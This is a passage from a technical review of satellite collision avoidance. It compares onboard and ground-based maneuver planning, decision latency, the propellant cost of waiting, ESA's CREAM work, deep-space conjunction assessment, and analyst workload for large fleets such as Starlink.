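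In *Autonomous collision avoidance with operational constraints*, Polli, Gonzalo and Colombo (2025) use this idea to find the maneuver that reaches a target Pc with the least fuel. Their semi-analytical method solves most of the problem with formulas and the rest with a short numerical search. An electric thruster may have to fire for hours, so the method divides the firing time into short slices and treats each as a small separate push. It adds up the effects, then removes the least effective slices until the maneuver only just reaches the target.

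The method can also leave out slices when the satellite is in the Earth's shadow and lacks solar power, limit how fast the satellite turns, or keep an instrument pointed at its target. In one test case, a pointing limit raised the required change in velocity by 14 percent, from 1.43 to 1.63 m/s.

Polli and colleagues tested the method on 1,438 conjunctions with a target Pc of 10⁻⁷, and it found a solution every time. Computing a short burn took at most 7 milliseconds. Computing a low-thrust maneuver took 2 milliseconds plus 14 for each orbital period, or 44 milliseconds for a maneuver planned over three orbits. Polli and colleagues do not name the processor, so a flight computer might be considerably slower, but even one a hundred times slower would need only a few seconds of a ten-minute cycle.

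*Convex Maneuver Planning for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (Vega, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a different approach, designed to guarantee that the solution it finds is the best one. The problem is nonconvex because a satellite can pass safely on either side of a piece of debris but not through the middle. A solver that improves a first guess step by step can therefore settle on the worse side.

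A one-dimensional example shows how their method handles this. Suppose the satellite moves along a line and must stay at least 2 km from the debris. If x is its position in kilometers relative to the debris, x must satisfy x² ≥ 4. The safe positions form two separate pieces, x ≤ −2 and x ≥ 2. The method replaces x² with a new unknown, X, and requires only that X ≥ 4 and X ≥ x². These two conditions are convex, so a solver can find the best answer without a first guess. If X equals x² in that answer, it is also the best answer to the original problem. The full method does the same with matrices that describe the satellite's motion and thrust at every step.

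The method minimizes the sum of the squared thrust, not fuel use. Suppose a push now moves the satellite twice as far by the TCA as an equal push later. Pushing only now uses the least fuel. Pushing at both times, twice as hard now as later, gives the smallest sum of squares but uses 20 percent more fuel. The resulting thrust is smoother and gentler, which suits electric thrusters. If the thrusters are too weak to reach the target Pc in time, a modified version balances thrust against the remaining risk.

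Vega and colleagues tried the method in three simulated examples, each planned over one orbit with a simulated CDM. In the first, the method reduced Pc from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, while a general-purpose solver converged on a solution that was 108 percent worse by the same measure. When they added a minimum thrust level, that solver stopped after 1,000 steps without converging, while the convex method found the best solution. However, the problem grows quickly as the plan gets longer, and they report no test on a flight processor. For now, there is stronger evidence that the semi-analytical method could run onboard.

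### ESA's onboard designs

Oliveira and colleagues compare four designs, the most ambitious of which puts both the risk calculation and the burn design onboard. In that design, the ground updates the satellite's small local catalog at every contact, and an onboard propagator projects the satellite's orbit forward from its latest measured position. The intended methods for designing the burn include those of Polli and colleagues, who worked on the same ESA project.

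Under this design, a satellite waits longer than Starlink's do before committing to a burn. Engineers first set a safety margin, the time the satellite needs to plan and carry out a maneuver. If the margin were three hours, the system might only monitor a conjunction until 12 hours before the TCA. It would then recalculate the risk several times per orbit and design a burn only if the risk was still too high with three hours left. Because the risk falls after most warnings, waiting should avoid many unnecessary burns, though it leaves less time to recover if something goes wrong.

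If the burn would cause a risky approach after the original one, the system can plan a follow-up maneuver by the same method.

The design includes a direct radio link for encounters between two satellites with compatible equipment. The satellites could exchange their latest positions and covariances and agree on a maneuver without going through the ground. The designers preferred radio to a laser because the messages are short and a laser would require precise pointing. The link does not help in encounters with debris or with satellites that lack the equipment.

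ESA has not yet tested such a system in orbit. Cerrada and colleagues completed the first design study for CREAM-IOD, the planned demonstration satellite, and concluded that the mission was ready for the next phase. They rated the ground software at levels 7 to 9 on the nine-level technology readiness scale and the onboard algorithms at level 5, which corresponds to testing in a relevant environment but not in space. In August 2025 ESA was still preparing the mission, along with "piggyback" tests in which the system would fly as software on other satellites.

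The satellite would be a CubeSat, a small spacecraft built from standard units, orbiting at an altitude of 450 to 600 km. Most of its experiments would run in software without firing the thruster. The designers chose a crowded region to get realistic conditions, but they do not plan to rely on real conjunctions, since a failure could endanger other satellites as well as their own. In tests of the link between satellites, ground systems would simulate the second satellite. The mission could therefore show that the algorithms run in orbit and produce sensible plans in time, but would provide much less evidence of how they perform in real encounters.

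### What the satellite cannot find out for itself

A satellite that measures its own position every few minutes still depends on others for the position of the object it must avoid. To find the uncertainty in their relative position, it adds the two variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 200 m for a debris fragment and 50 m for the satellite, the combined standard deviation is √(200² + 50²), or about 206 m. If the satellite measured its own position perfectly, this would fall only to 200 m. Recomputing the risk every ten minutes therefore helps little until someone tracks the fragment again.

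Most debris is too small for the catalog, so it does not appear in any upload. ESA estimates that there are over 1.2 million pieces larger than 1 cm, about twice the US estimate. In low orbit, an onboard camera cannot easily detect this debris early enough to avoid it. At a closing speed of 10 km per second, an object first seen 1,000 km away arrives in 100 seconds. Even an immediate change in speed of 10 cm per second would move the satellite only about 10 m by then. In a preliminary assessment, Oliveira and colleagues judged that a camera could detect unknown objects in geosynchronous orbit, where relative speeds are lower. Stargaze works in low orbit because it combines sightings from thousands of satellites, but someone still has to send the result to each satellite.

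SpaceX's report to the FCC shows how often missing data defeats the onboard system. Between December 2025 and May 2026, a period with more than 200,000 avoidance maneuvers, the company recorded 22 cases in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched objects without adequate screening or predictions | 5 |
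| Other satellites that maneuvered, with inaccurate or missing ephemerides | 2 |
| Outages of Space-Track.org, the website that delivers the military's CDMs | 3 |

RBSP A, a poorly tracked object with large booms, accounted for five of the 12 tracking cases. SpaceX, which classified the cases itself, does not attribute any of the 22 to its onboard software. Its threshold is so low that failing to meet it does not mean a collision was likely. But the outages show that Starlink satellites still depended on the military's warnings in 2026, even with Stargaze in operation.

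Better tracking cannot reveal the maneuvers that other operators have planned. Hejduk and colleagues consider the onboard cycle adequate for debris, whose motion is mostly predictable, but say that encounters with active satellites require advance agreement on who will move. SpaceX reports that some operators stop sharing ephemerides for long periods or share them too late for screening, and that others publish physically impossible trajectories.

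Some operators also publish covariances that are far too small, which can make a dangerous approach look safe. In the 500 m example, if an operator's published σ made the combined uncertainty 50 m, the miss would be ten standard deviations and Pc would be practically zero. If the true combined uncertainty were 200 m, Pc would be 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. The onboard software would calculate Pc correctly from either input, but with the false covariance it would not maneuver the satellite.

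## Latency and the latest time for a decision

The decision deadline is the last moment an operator can decide to move a satellite and still avoid the other object. It depends on how soon a command can reach the satellite and how long the satellite must drift after the burn to get far enough from its old path. Delays in tracking, screening and analysis determine how old the operator's information is by then.

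### Where the time goes

According to SpaceX, conventional sensors observe an object only a limited number of times a day, so the newest measurement of a debris fragment can be hours old before anyone uses it. It then waits up to eight hours for the next military screening. *Astroscale’s Activities on Late Collision Avoidance and the CREAM 2 Programme* (Tenacci, Cabral et al., 2022) reports that operators in low orbit get their first warning up to seven days ahead and an update once or twice a day. They usually start preparing a maneuver two to three days before the time of closest approach (TCA).

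People then have to analyze the risk, decide what to do and design a burn. If the other object is an active satellite, they also have to contact its operator, which NASA says is still done by telephone or email. The planned path itself has to be screened, and operators allow 16 hours for this in case the plan misses one screening run.

Operators can upload the finished command only when the satellite is in contact with a ground station. Tenacci and colleagues note that satellites have traditionally used a single station. According to GMV (2024), a Spanish company that develops collision avoidance software for ESA, satellites in low orbit usually have a few contacts per day. The upload takes minutes. The burn also takes only minutes with a chemical thruster, but it may take hours with an electric one.

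The radio signal's travel time adds very little delay. A satellite 550 km up and just above the horizon is about 2,700 km from the ground station, and a signal covers that distance in 9 milliseconds. Even relaying the signal through a satellite in geosynchronous orbit takes only about a quarter of a second.

### Two time budgets

The table lists the steps between a sensor's new measurement of a debris fragment and the TCA for two satellites. One has a single ground station, uses the military screenings and has the longest wait at each step. The other has continuous links, on-demand screening and software that plans the burn. The times for analysis, upload and burn are illustrative, as is the ten-hour gap between contacts, although a station at middle latitudes can often contact a satellite on two or three orbits in a row and then not for many hours.

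| Step | One ground station | Continuous links |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next screening | 8 h | 5 min |
| Risk analysis, decision and burn design | 3 h | 5 min |
| Screening of the planned path | 8 h | 5 min |
| Wait for a ground contact | 10 h | None |
| Upload | 10 min | Seconds |
| Burn with a chemical thruster | 10 min | 10 min |
| Drift to a safe distance, one orbit | 1.6 h | 1.6 h |
| **Total** | **About 31 h** | **About 2 h** |

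A missed screening would raise the first total to 39 hours. By comparison, *Human Spaceflight Conjunction Operations* (Howorth, 2011) gives more than 28 hours for the International Space Station's standard planning process at the time. Some of those hours were spent on checks. The station's first attempt at an avoidance maneuver, in 1999, failed after a series of errors by everyone involved, and the partners responded by clarifying procedures and testing the maneuver commands.

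An hour of human review would add about 3 percent to the first total but 50 percent to the second. Human review accounts for little of the delay in a slow system, and it becomes the largest avoidable delay only after the operator has reduced the others.

The decision deadline can be much later than these totals suggest, because the operator can design and screen a burn while still monitoring the risk. Only the contact, the upload, the burn and the drift have to come after the final decision. With continuous links, the deadline is about two hours before the TCA. With one ground station, it is the last contact before the burn has to start, which could be anywhere from 2 to 12 hours before the TCA. Two conjunctions of the same satellite can therefore have deadlines ten hours apart because of where the ground station is.

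### What waiting costs

A burn along the direction of flight works mainly by changing how long each orbit takes. If a satellite with speed v speeds up by Δv, its orbit grows by a fraction 2Δv/v. The orbital period is proportional to the 3/2 power of the orbit's size, so it grows by 3Δv/v. The satellite then falls behind its old position by that fraction of the distance it travels, which is v times t:

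along-track shift ≈ 3 · Δv · t

A burn against the direction of flight has the opposite effect, and the satellite arrives early.

| Time from burn to TCA | Shift from a burn of 1 cm/s | Burn needed for a 1 km shift |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2.6 km | 0.39 cm/s |
| 5 hours | 540 m | 1.9 cm/s |
| One orbit (96 minutes) | 170 m | 5.8 cm/s |

Waiting from 24 hours before closest approach until the last orbit means the same shift takes 15 times as much propellant. The amounts are still small, since a 5.8 cm/s change in speed would take a little over 200 grams of hydrazine for a satellite the size of Envisat. Sheikh, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, optimized maneuvers that avoid an object by at least 1 km and then return the satellite to its place in a constellation. Starting these maneuvers earlier also generally reduced the total change in speed needed, but the whole maneuver took longer.

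The formula fails if less than about one orbit remains. A satellite that speeds up first moves ahead of where it would have been without the burn. It slows down as it climbs, loses its lead about 19 minutes after the burn, and then falls behind. A burn along the track 19 minutes before the TCA would therefore produce no along-track shift at the TCA. Reiter (2017), in a thesis on rapid collision avoidance, treats warnings of less than half an orbit as a separate problem, in which the planner must work out the direction and duration of the thrust afresh.

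The effect of the shift also depends on the geometry of the encounter, because only the part perpendicular to the objects' relative motion increases the miss distance. If both objects are in circular orbits at the same height and their directions of flight differ by an angle φ, that part is a fraction cos(φ/2) of the shift. At 90 degrees, a shift of 540 m adds at most about 380 m to the miss distance. At 170 degrees, when the objects meet almost head-on, it adds only 47 m, because a satellite that arrives late on the same track is still in the other object's way.

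In a head-on encounter, the operator can separate the objects by height instead of along the track. Speeding up by 1 cm/s raises the opposite side of the orbit by about 37 m. The effect is greatest half an orbit after the burn and disappears after a full orbit, when the satellite returns to the height of the burn. Burning a day earlier gains no extra height, so the decision can wait until 48 minutes before the TCA, minus the time needed for the upload and the burn. A small separation in height can also reduce the collision risk more than a large one along the track, since analysts can usually predict height much more accurately.

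Weak thrusters need more time to move a satellite. If a thruster fires continuously until the TCA with an acceleration a, each push has less time to act than the one before it, and the total shift is about 1.5·a·t². A thrust of 1 millinewton on a 200 kg satellite gives an acceleration of 0.005 mm/s². A shift of 1 km then takes 3.2 hours, and half the time gives only a quarter of the shift. Cerrada and colleagues add that electric thrusters need preparation, such as heating the cathode and gradually building up thrust. Operators of satellites with electric thrusters therefore have to decide earlier, when the risk is less certain, so they are likely to make more unnecessary maneuvers.

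### What waiting gains

In the base example, halving σ to 100 m with the predicted miss distance unchanged cut the probability of collision (Pc) from 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. An operator using SpaceX's threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁷ would have had to move the satellite based on the earlier estimate but not the later one.

An operator using the usual collision probability (Pc) threshold of 10⁻⁴ would not have maneuvered in either case. Suppose instead that the predicted miss is 400 m. With σ at 200 m, Pc is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ and the operator has to act. If σ then halves, there is about a 17 percent chance that Pc will still be above the threshold, allowing for changes in the predicted miss.

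If σ halves between 24 and 5 hours before the TCA, an operator who waits until 5 hours has to maneuver in about one case out of six, whereas one who acts at 24 hours maneuvers every time. Each late maneuver needs almost five times as much propellant for the same shift, so on average waiting uses about 80 percent as much propellant as acting early. The larger gain is that the satellite stays in service in the other five cases. The late maneuver can also aim for a smaller miss distance. To bring Pc down to 10⁻⁶, the satellite has to pass about 755 m from the fragment if σ is 200 m, but only about 410 m if σ is 100 m.

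Delaying the decision helps only if new tracking data arrives in the meantime. If nobody observes either object between the earlier and later decision times, the predicted uncertainty at the time of closest approach (TCA) stays essentially the same, and the later maneuver takes more propellant. A later deadline therefore does little for an operator whose warnings arrive only once or twice a day. Waiting also leaves less time to recover from errors. The control team can retry an upload that fails 24 hours before the TCA, but not one that fails at the last contact before the maneuver.

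### Getting a command to the satellite late

ESA's program for automating collision avoidance, CREAM, aimed to reduce these delays. *First Results of ESA's Collision Risk Assessment and Automated Mitigation Programme* (Schaus, Andriof and colleagues, 2022) lists the program's main aims as less manual work, a shorter time between the decision and the TCA, and fewer false alerts. To shorten that time, the program studied moving some calculations onboard and giving the ground a way to send or cancel a command very late.

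In March 2022, ESA awarded CREAM 2, an €800,000 study of late commands, to a group led by the satellite-servicing company Astroscale, according to SpaceWatch.Global (2022). The group considered more ground stations, data relays and the signal of Galileo, Europe's satellite-navigation system. Klaus Merz, who coordinates CREAM, said in ESA's announcement that late access to spacecraft would allow "later involvement of human operators and analysts" and reduce false alarms. On this view, faster links give people more time and reduce the need to hand the decision to the satellite.

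In January 2024 GMV described an extension of the study that would use Galileo's Return Link Service. The service normally sends people who activate a distress beacon confirmation that rescuers have received their alert. Galileo satellites broadcast this confirmation in their navigation signal, so a satellite with a compatible receiver could pick up a command the same way, without waiting for a ground station. GMV expects that operators could then decide much closer to the conjunction and make fewer maneuvers.

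A short return-link message carries only 80 bits and takes eight seconds to transmit. That is enough to approve or cancel a burn already stored onboard, or to choose one from a list, but hardly enough to describe a new burn in detail. A navigation receiver also cannot reply, so the control team would need another link to confirm that the satellite had received the command. The European Union's *Galileo Search and Rescue Service Definition Document* (2024) warns that the service's total delay can vary by region. The Iridium terminal planned for CREAM-IOD, which its designers chose based on the CREAM 2 analysis, can both send and receive.

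Operators can save time by preparing a burn in advance, as the International Space Station partners did. In 2012, after a warning that came only six hours before a conjunction, they created a procedure with a burn of fixed size, which avoids the long calculations for a tailored one. The ATV cargo ship first used the procedure on October 27, 2014, according to Jean-Michel Bois, who headed ESA's ATV mission team. The ship's burn at 17:42 GMT changed the station's speed by 0.5 m/s. By 20:13, when a fragment of Cosmos 2251 was due to cross the station's orbit, the burn had shifted the station about 14 km along its path.

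*European space debris avoidance manoeuvre succeeds* (Research Professional News, 2014) reports that the International Space Station team took 2 hours instead of the usual 24 to respond to a debris threat. Analysts still checked the new path for other debris before the burn. The faster procedure uses a fixed burn, which is usually larger than necessary and can disturb the schedule for visiting spacecraft, so the 24-hour procedure remained standard. *The International Space Station adjusts its orbit to avoid space debris* (NPR, 2024) reports that NASA said the partners could respond within a few hours if necessary. The station's record shows that people on the ground can manage a late maneuver, but few satellites have a control team on duty around the clock, as the station does.

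### A warning with five hours left

SpaceX uses the event that its Stargaze system detected in late 2025 to argue for a faster process. Five hours before the closest approach, another company's satellite made an unannounced burn that cut the predicted miss distance from about 9,000 m to 60 m. The Starlink satellite planned its response within an hour of the detection. SpaceX concludes that the response might have failed if observations had been less frequent, screening had taken longer, or the reaction had needed human approval.

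Slow screening would very probably have prevented any effective response. When runs are eight hours apart, there is a three-in-eight chance that none falls within a given five-hour period. At most one can, so the operator could not have used one run to find the new approach and another to check the avoidance path. Infrequent observations would have caused a similar problem, because screening can't account for a burn that hasn't been detected.

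Human approval would have had a much smaller effect. If the satellite needed to shift by 800 m, a burn of about 1.9 cm/s would have been enough with four hours remaining. An hour of review would have raised that to 2.5 cm/s, and two hours to 3.7 cm/s. A thruster that accelerates the satellite at only 0.05 mm/s² could produce 3.7 cm/s in about 12 minutes. SpaceX does not give the uncertainty or the geometry of the encounter, so the required burns may have been larger, especially if the satellites met nearly head-on. Still, a review of an hour or two would probably have left enough time to maneuver.

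That assumes that someone answers. In the Aeolus case, nobody did because of a paging fault. Getting no response endangers a late maneuver more than waiting an hour for one.

The event also does not show that the decision had to be made aboard the satellite. The satellite depended on conjunction data messages (CDMs) from SpaceX's screening platform for information about the other operator's burn. A link that can deliver a CDM in time can usually deliver a maneuver command too, so software on the ground could have processed the same message, designed an avoidance burn and uploaded it. The onboard planner would have had a clear advantage only if the link had failed after the warning arrived.

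For a satellite with one ground station, a relay terminal is a better remedy than onboard planning, which would not have solved the problem. Neither the warning nor a command could reach the satellite unless a contact fell within the five hours, and the ground could use that contact to upload a fully planned burn. The satellite could then refine the decision with its own latest position, but this helps little when most of the uncertainty comes from the other object.

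Two French companies are trying to build the automatic ground system that this alternative needs. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Look Up selects Skynopy to advance automated satellite collision avoidance* describes a plan to connect Look Up's radars and risk software to Skynopy's network of 17 ground station sites, so that the system can go from detection to command automatically. The companies will start with a radio simulator and, if the design passes review, try the whole sequence on a working satellite. Until that test, SpaceX has the stronger evidence because its onboard system handled a real late warning.

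An earlier warning would have removed most of the time pressure. SpaceX says operators are the most reliable source for their own satellites' trajectories, and it publishes new predictions for its own every hour. If the other operator had shared its planned burn, SpaceX could have found the conjunction before the burn.

### The Moon and Mars

A signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, but a spacecraft in low lunar orbit can be behind the Moon, out of direct contact with the Earth, for up to about 45 minutes of each two-hour orbit. A signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a round trip can take 44 minutes even with a perfect link, and mission teams have to share a limited number of large antennas. Other parts of the process currently take much longer than these delays, so the delays make a weaker case for deciding onboard than they seem to.

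Collision warnings at Mars and the Moon depend on the trajectories that operators share. NASA's *Multimission Automated Deepspace Conjunction Assessment Process (MADCAP)* describes the service at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California that compares these trajectories. The service has covered both bodies since 2011.

Two orbits in different planes can meet only where the planes cross, so MADCAP compares the heights of the two orbits at that point and the times at which the spacecraft pass it. If both differences are below limits set by the mission teams, and the event is less than 14 days away, MADCAP reports a "red event". It does not normally rely on Pc, because mission teams have seldom supplied covariances.

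*Conjunction Assessment Process For Mars Orbiters* (Berry and Guinn, 2022) describes a process in which the software runs once a day. After a red event, a MADCAP representative contacts the navigation teams within 24 hours, and together they agree on a response. A new trajectory may wait a day for screening, and the teams may wait another day for the call. By comparison, the 44-minute signal round trip is about 3 percent of a day.

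Their example from July 2020 shows why nobody needed to hurry. MADCAP predicted that two NASA orbiters, Mars Odyssey and MAVEN, would cross in two weeks with 1.5 km between their orbits and 169 seconds between their arrivals. The limits were 4.1 km and 257 seconds, so this was a red event. The limits are meant to equal three standard deviations and grow with the age of the prediction. For MAVEN, the timing limit in seconds was

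2.1 + 2.8t + 1.23t²

where t is the number of days from the submission of the trajectory to the close approach. At 13.3 days this gives 257 seconds, but at three days only 22. If a new trajectory three days before the event had still predicted a gap of 169 seconds, MADCAP would no longer have classed it as a red event. The recommended action was to "watch", and MAVEN's team expected to have chances to maneuver more than a week later.

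Traffic around Mars is light. *Deep-space Conjunction Assessment* (Tarzi, Berry and colleagues, 2024) reports that no conjunction there required a response in 2023. The Moon is busier, and the number of cases rose sharply that year, mainly because three orbiters from the United States, India and South Korea use similar low polar orbits. In October 2021, MADCAP predicted that the orbits of the American and Indian spacecraft would come within 8 m of each other and that the two spacecraft would reach that point 0.08 seconds apart. The teams met several times, and the Indian orbiter moved.

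In January 2024 the South Korean orbiter moved to avoid SLIM, a Japanese lander, although Pc was only 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. SLIM was due to maneuver just before the conjunction, so its position at the TCA was very uncertain. Waiting would not have helped, because the Korean team could not get the information it needed until almost the last moment. The orbiter's maneuver added minutes between the two spacecraft's arrivals.

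Much of the delay in MADCAP comes from manual work. Tarzi and colleagues say that missions outside NASA's Deep Space Network have to email their trajectories, and that MADCAP's staff then load the files by hand. Staff also have to start any extra run manually, sometimes outside working hours. In 2024 the team was planning a server that would start a run automatically when a mission uploaded a file. For missions at the Moon, this could save far more time than any cut in signal delay.

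The signal delay would matter more if a Mars orbiter had only a few hours' warning. Such short warning is most likely during aerobraking, when a spacecraft repeatedly dips into the atmosphere to shrink its orbit and each pass changes its path by an amount nobody can predict exactly. Berry and Guinn report that six of the 27 maneuvers Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter made during aerobraking were to avoid possible collisions with other spacecraft.

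But an onboard planner would have less information at Mars than in low Earth orbit. Mars has no satellite-navigation system, so teams on Earth calculate the orbiter's position from radio tracking. The other spacecraft's trajectory also comes from Earth. To respond to a late change without waiting for the ground, the orbiter would need to measure its own orbit and get the other spacecraft's position directly, for example by radio.

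## How many decisions people can review

Analysts usually have time to spend an hour reviewing a single conjunction before its deadline. In a large fleet, many more alerts arrive during that hour, and each one needs an analyst. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) reports that many organizations still keep analysts on call around the clock for go/no-go decisions, because a wrong decision could result in the loss of a satellite. In *Low Earth orbits are getting crowded* (2022), ESA predicts that as alerts multiply, operators will be unable to respond to all of them manually.

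### A workload model

If each analyst works 40 hours a week, an operator needs roughly

analysts = satellites × alerts per satellite per week × hours per alert / 40

The usual figure for alerts comes from ESA's *Automating collision avoidance* (2019), which reported that a typical satellite in low orbit received hundreds of alerts a week, and that for ESA's own satellites about two a week needed detailed follow-up by an analyst. GMV repeated the figure in 2022, calling these alerts "actionable". If each of 10,000 satellites produced two such alerts a week, and each alert took an hour to review, the work would take 20,000 hours a week, or 500 full-time analysts. That would be expensive, but a company that can run 10,000 satellites could probably afford it. However, ESA wrote of "hours of analysis" for each alert, and at three hours each the work would require 1,500 analysts.

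The result also depends on which stage of the process people review. In a 2021 case study for the United Nations, ESA reported that a satellite like its Earth-observing Sentinels exceeded the threshold for informing the control team roughly once a month and maneuvered roughly once every four months. The table applies these rates, and Starlink's recent one, to 10,000 satellites.

| What people review | Rate per satellite | Cases per week | Analysts, at one hour each |
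|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that need follow-up (ESA, 2019) | 2 a week | 20,000 | 500 |
| Alerts passed to the control team (ESA, 2021) | 1 a month | 2,300 | 58 |
| Maneuvers (ESA, 2021) | 3 a year | 580 | 14 |
| Maneuvers (Starlink, 2025–26) | 42 a year | 8,100 | 200 |

If ESA's two sets of figures describe similar satellites, only about 3 percent of the alerts that analysts examined led to a maneuver. Software can do much of the early work. *ESA's Collision Avoidance Service*, by Merz, Siminski and colleagues, reports that by 2021 ESA's system downloaded the warnings, calculated the risks and worked out a default maneuver for high-risk conjunctions before an analyst got involved.

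The model greatly underestimates the number of analysts a small fleet needs. In *ESA's Collision Avoidance System at ESOC*, Schaus, Weber and colleagues describe the team that has protected the Sentinels since 2022, usually five or six satellites at a time. At two hours a week per satellite, the work would take less than a third of one analyst's time. But the team had trained six people by 2024, and it also keeps a dedicated on-call phone and maintains its own software. Staffing a single desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs, however few alerts arrive.

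A large fleet has more trouble with surges in alerts. Shepperd's *How to Categorize an Avoidance Maneuver* describes one cause at Iridium, which operates 80 communications satellites. During a solar storm in May 2024, predictions became so uncertain that for about half of the conjunctions, even a predicted direct hit would not have reached Iridium's threshold. As the uncertainty shrinks after such a storm, some of these conjunctions can become alerts at about the same time.

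Suppose alerts for 10,000 satellites double for one day, from about 120 an hour to 240. An operator with 600 analysts, 20 percent more than it needs on average, would end the day with about 2,300 cases waiting. A new alert would then wait 16 hours for an analyst unless the team sorted the cases by deadline. The backlog would take four more days to clear.

### Why conjunctions grow faster than fleets

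In a band of altitudes where satellites fly on independent paths, the number of close approaches grows roughly with the square of the number of satellites. Each satellite sweeps through a volume A·v in a given time, where A is the area of a circle around it that counts as "close" and v is the typical relative speed. If N satellites share a band of volume V, each one meets about N·A·v/V others. Multiplying by N counts every meeting twice, so the total is

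close approaches per unit of time ≈ N² · A · v / 2V

A band 10 km thick at an altitude of 550 km has a volume of about 6 billion cubic kilometers. If a close approach means passing within 1 km, and the relative speed is 10 km per second, a satellite sweeps through 2.7 million cubic kilometers a day. With 1,000 satellites in the band, each has a close approach about every two days, and there are about 225 a day in total. With 2,000 satellites, each has almost one a day, and the total is about 900.

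Growth with the square of the number of satellites applies only to encounters between satellites. If the amount of debris stays the same, doubling the fleet doubles its encounters with debris. Operators space out their own satellites to keep them from approaching each other, so the rapid growth comes mainly from different operators sharing a band. ESA's alerts for 2021 show that this growth matters most at lower altitudes, where satellites more often met small satellites and constellations. At higher altitudes, they more often met debris from a few large breakups.

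Growing a fleet from 10,000 to 20,000 satellites would raise the number of analysts needed from 500 to 1,000 if every alert concerned debris. The number would rise to 2,000 if every alert concerned another satellite and all traffic in the band had doubled. DLR expects more than 100,000 satellites in orbit by 2030. Reviewing alerts for 100,000 satellites would take 5,000 analysts, even if each satellite still had only two alerts a week.

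Counts of warnings can exaggerate this growth. According to DLR, the US military produced about 600,000 conjunction data messages (CDMs) a day in 2023, three times as many as in 2020. But Shepperd points out that operators had asked for larger screening volumes, which bring in more harmless passes. He distinguishes CDMs, which give general information about nearby objects, from alerts, which signal a possible problem. The number of CDMs within a fixed volume around each Iridium satellite, at 780 km, had leveled off by 2024 while the total kept rising.

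### Starlink's maneuver counts

SpaceX reported in July 2026 that its satellites had made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers from December 2025 through May 2026, or about 1,140 a day, one every 76 seconds. First-generation satellites made 65,137 of these maneuvers, an average of 36 per satellite per year, and second-generation satellites made 142,015, an average of 46. Reviewing every maneuver would take about 200 full-time analysts at an hour per maneuver, or 17 at five minutes per maneuver.

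| Six months to | Maneuvers | Pc threshold |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2,219 | 10⁻⁵ |
| November 2024 | 50,666 | 10⁻⁶ |
| May 2025 | 144,404 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| November 2025 | 148,696 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| May 2026 | 207,152 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The first count comes from Space Intel Report and the second from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025). The count then nearly tripled in six months, but SpaceX had lowered its threshold. De Selding warns in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that this makes it hard to draw conclusions about the orbital environment.

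The new threshold should have made little difference for well-tracked objects. In the base example, with σ at 200 m, a satellite has to move if the predicted miss is below 755 m at the old threshold and below 820 m at the new one. The number of passes within a given distance grows with the square of that distance, so the change adds about 18 percent to the number of required maneuvers. For a poorly tracked object with σ at 5 km, the lower threshold nearly triples that number. SpaceX also applies miss-distance criteria but does not report their effect, so readers cannot tell from its totals how much of the jump came from the threshold.

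The latest increase is easier to interpret because Altagrove's repost of de Selding's article gives the same maneuver threshold that SpaceX used in 2026. De Selding reports 148,696 maneuvers by a fleet of more than 9,000 satellites in the half-year to November 2025. The count then rose by 39 percent. SpaceX's rates per satellite imply an average fleet of about 9,800 in the later period. If the earlier average was 9,000, the fleet grew by 9 percent and the annual rate per satellite rose by 28 percent, from 33 to 42 maneuvers. If the earlier average was lower, fleet growth accounts for more of the increase.

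Some of the rise may be temporary. Thubron (2026), in *Starlink to lower SpaceX satellites as near-misses pile up*, reports that SpaceX planned to lower about 4,400 satellites from 550 km to 480 km during 2026, a move that takes them across other satellites' orbits. The company expects fewer conjunctions at the lower altitude because there is less debris there. Comparisons over longer periods mix all these causes. Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, reports more than 355,000 maneuvers in a year, over three times the total for 2024, but SpaceX changed its threshold for maneuvering between the two periods.

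Comparing operators is even harder. Iridium's software chooses routine burns that also reduce collision risk. Shepperd explains that Iridium counts such a burn as routine if this software runs before the avoidance process. If it runs afterwards, the same conjunction produces an avoidance maneuver.

### Would a higher threshold make review manageable?

Arguably, SpaceX has created most of this workload itself. The company attributed its 2021 count more to its own standard than to the dangers of its orbit. If its satellites maneuvered as rarely as ESA's Sentinels, about three times a year, a fleet of 9,800 would make about 80 maneuvers a day instead of 1,140. Fourteen analysts could then spend an hour on each. The comparison is rough because the Sentinels are larger and fly higher.

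Even at the usual maneuver threshold of 10⁻⁴, ESA's analysts examined about two alerts per satellite per week. Raising the threshold saves most of the review work only if people also stop examining the cases below it.

Some of those cases are dangerous. With a combined radius of 10 m, Pc cannot reach 10⁻⁴ once σ exceeds about 700 m, even if the predicted miss distance is zero. An operator using that threshold never moves for such an object unless better tracking arrives in time. At SpaceX's threshold, the corresponding limit on σ is about 13 km.

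COMSPOC, a company that develops software for tracking and predicting orbits, has estimated what this costs. SpaceNews' *Improved thresholds and SSA accuracy can reduce most satellite collision risk* gives the results of its 2026 model of low Earth orbit:

| Pc threshold | Quality of orbit data | Collision risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Current | 7% |
| 10⁻⁶ | Current | 75% |
| 10⁻⁴ | Ten times more accurate | About 75% |
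| 10⁻⁶ | Ten times more accurate | 92% |

By this estimate, an operator that raised its threshold from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ would leave 93 percent of the risk in place instead of 25 percent.

The usual threshold of 10⁻⁴ performs far better in ESA's model. *Risk reduction and collision risk thresholds for missions operated at ESA*, by Merz, Bastida Virgili and Braun, considers a large satellite in a polar orbit at about 600 km. With orbit data half a day old at closest approach, the satellite would make 1.7 maneuvers a year and remove more than 98 percent of the risk from cataloged objects. With data two days old, it would make three maneuvers a year and remove 95 percent.

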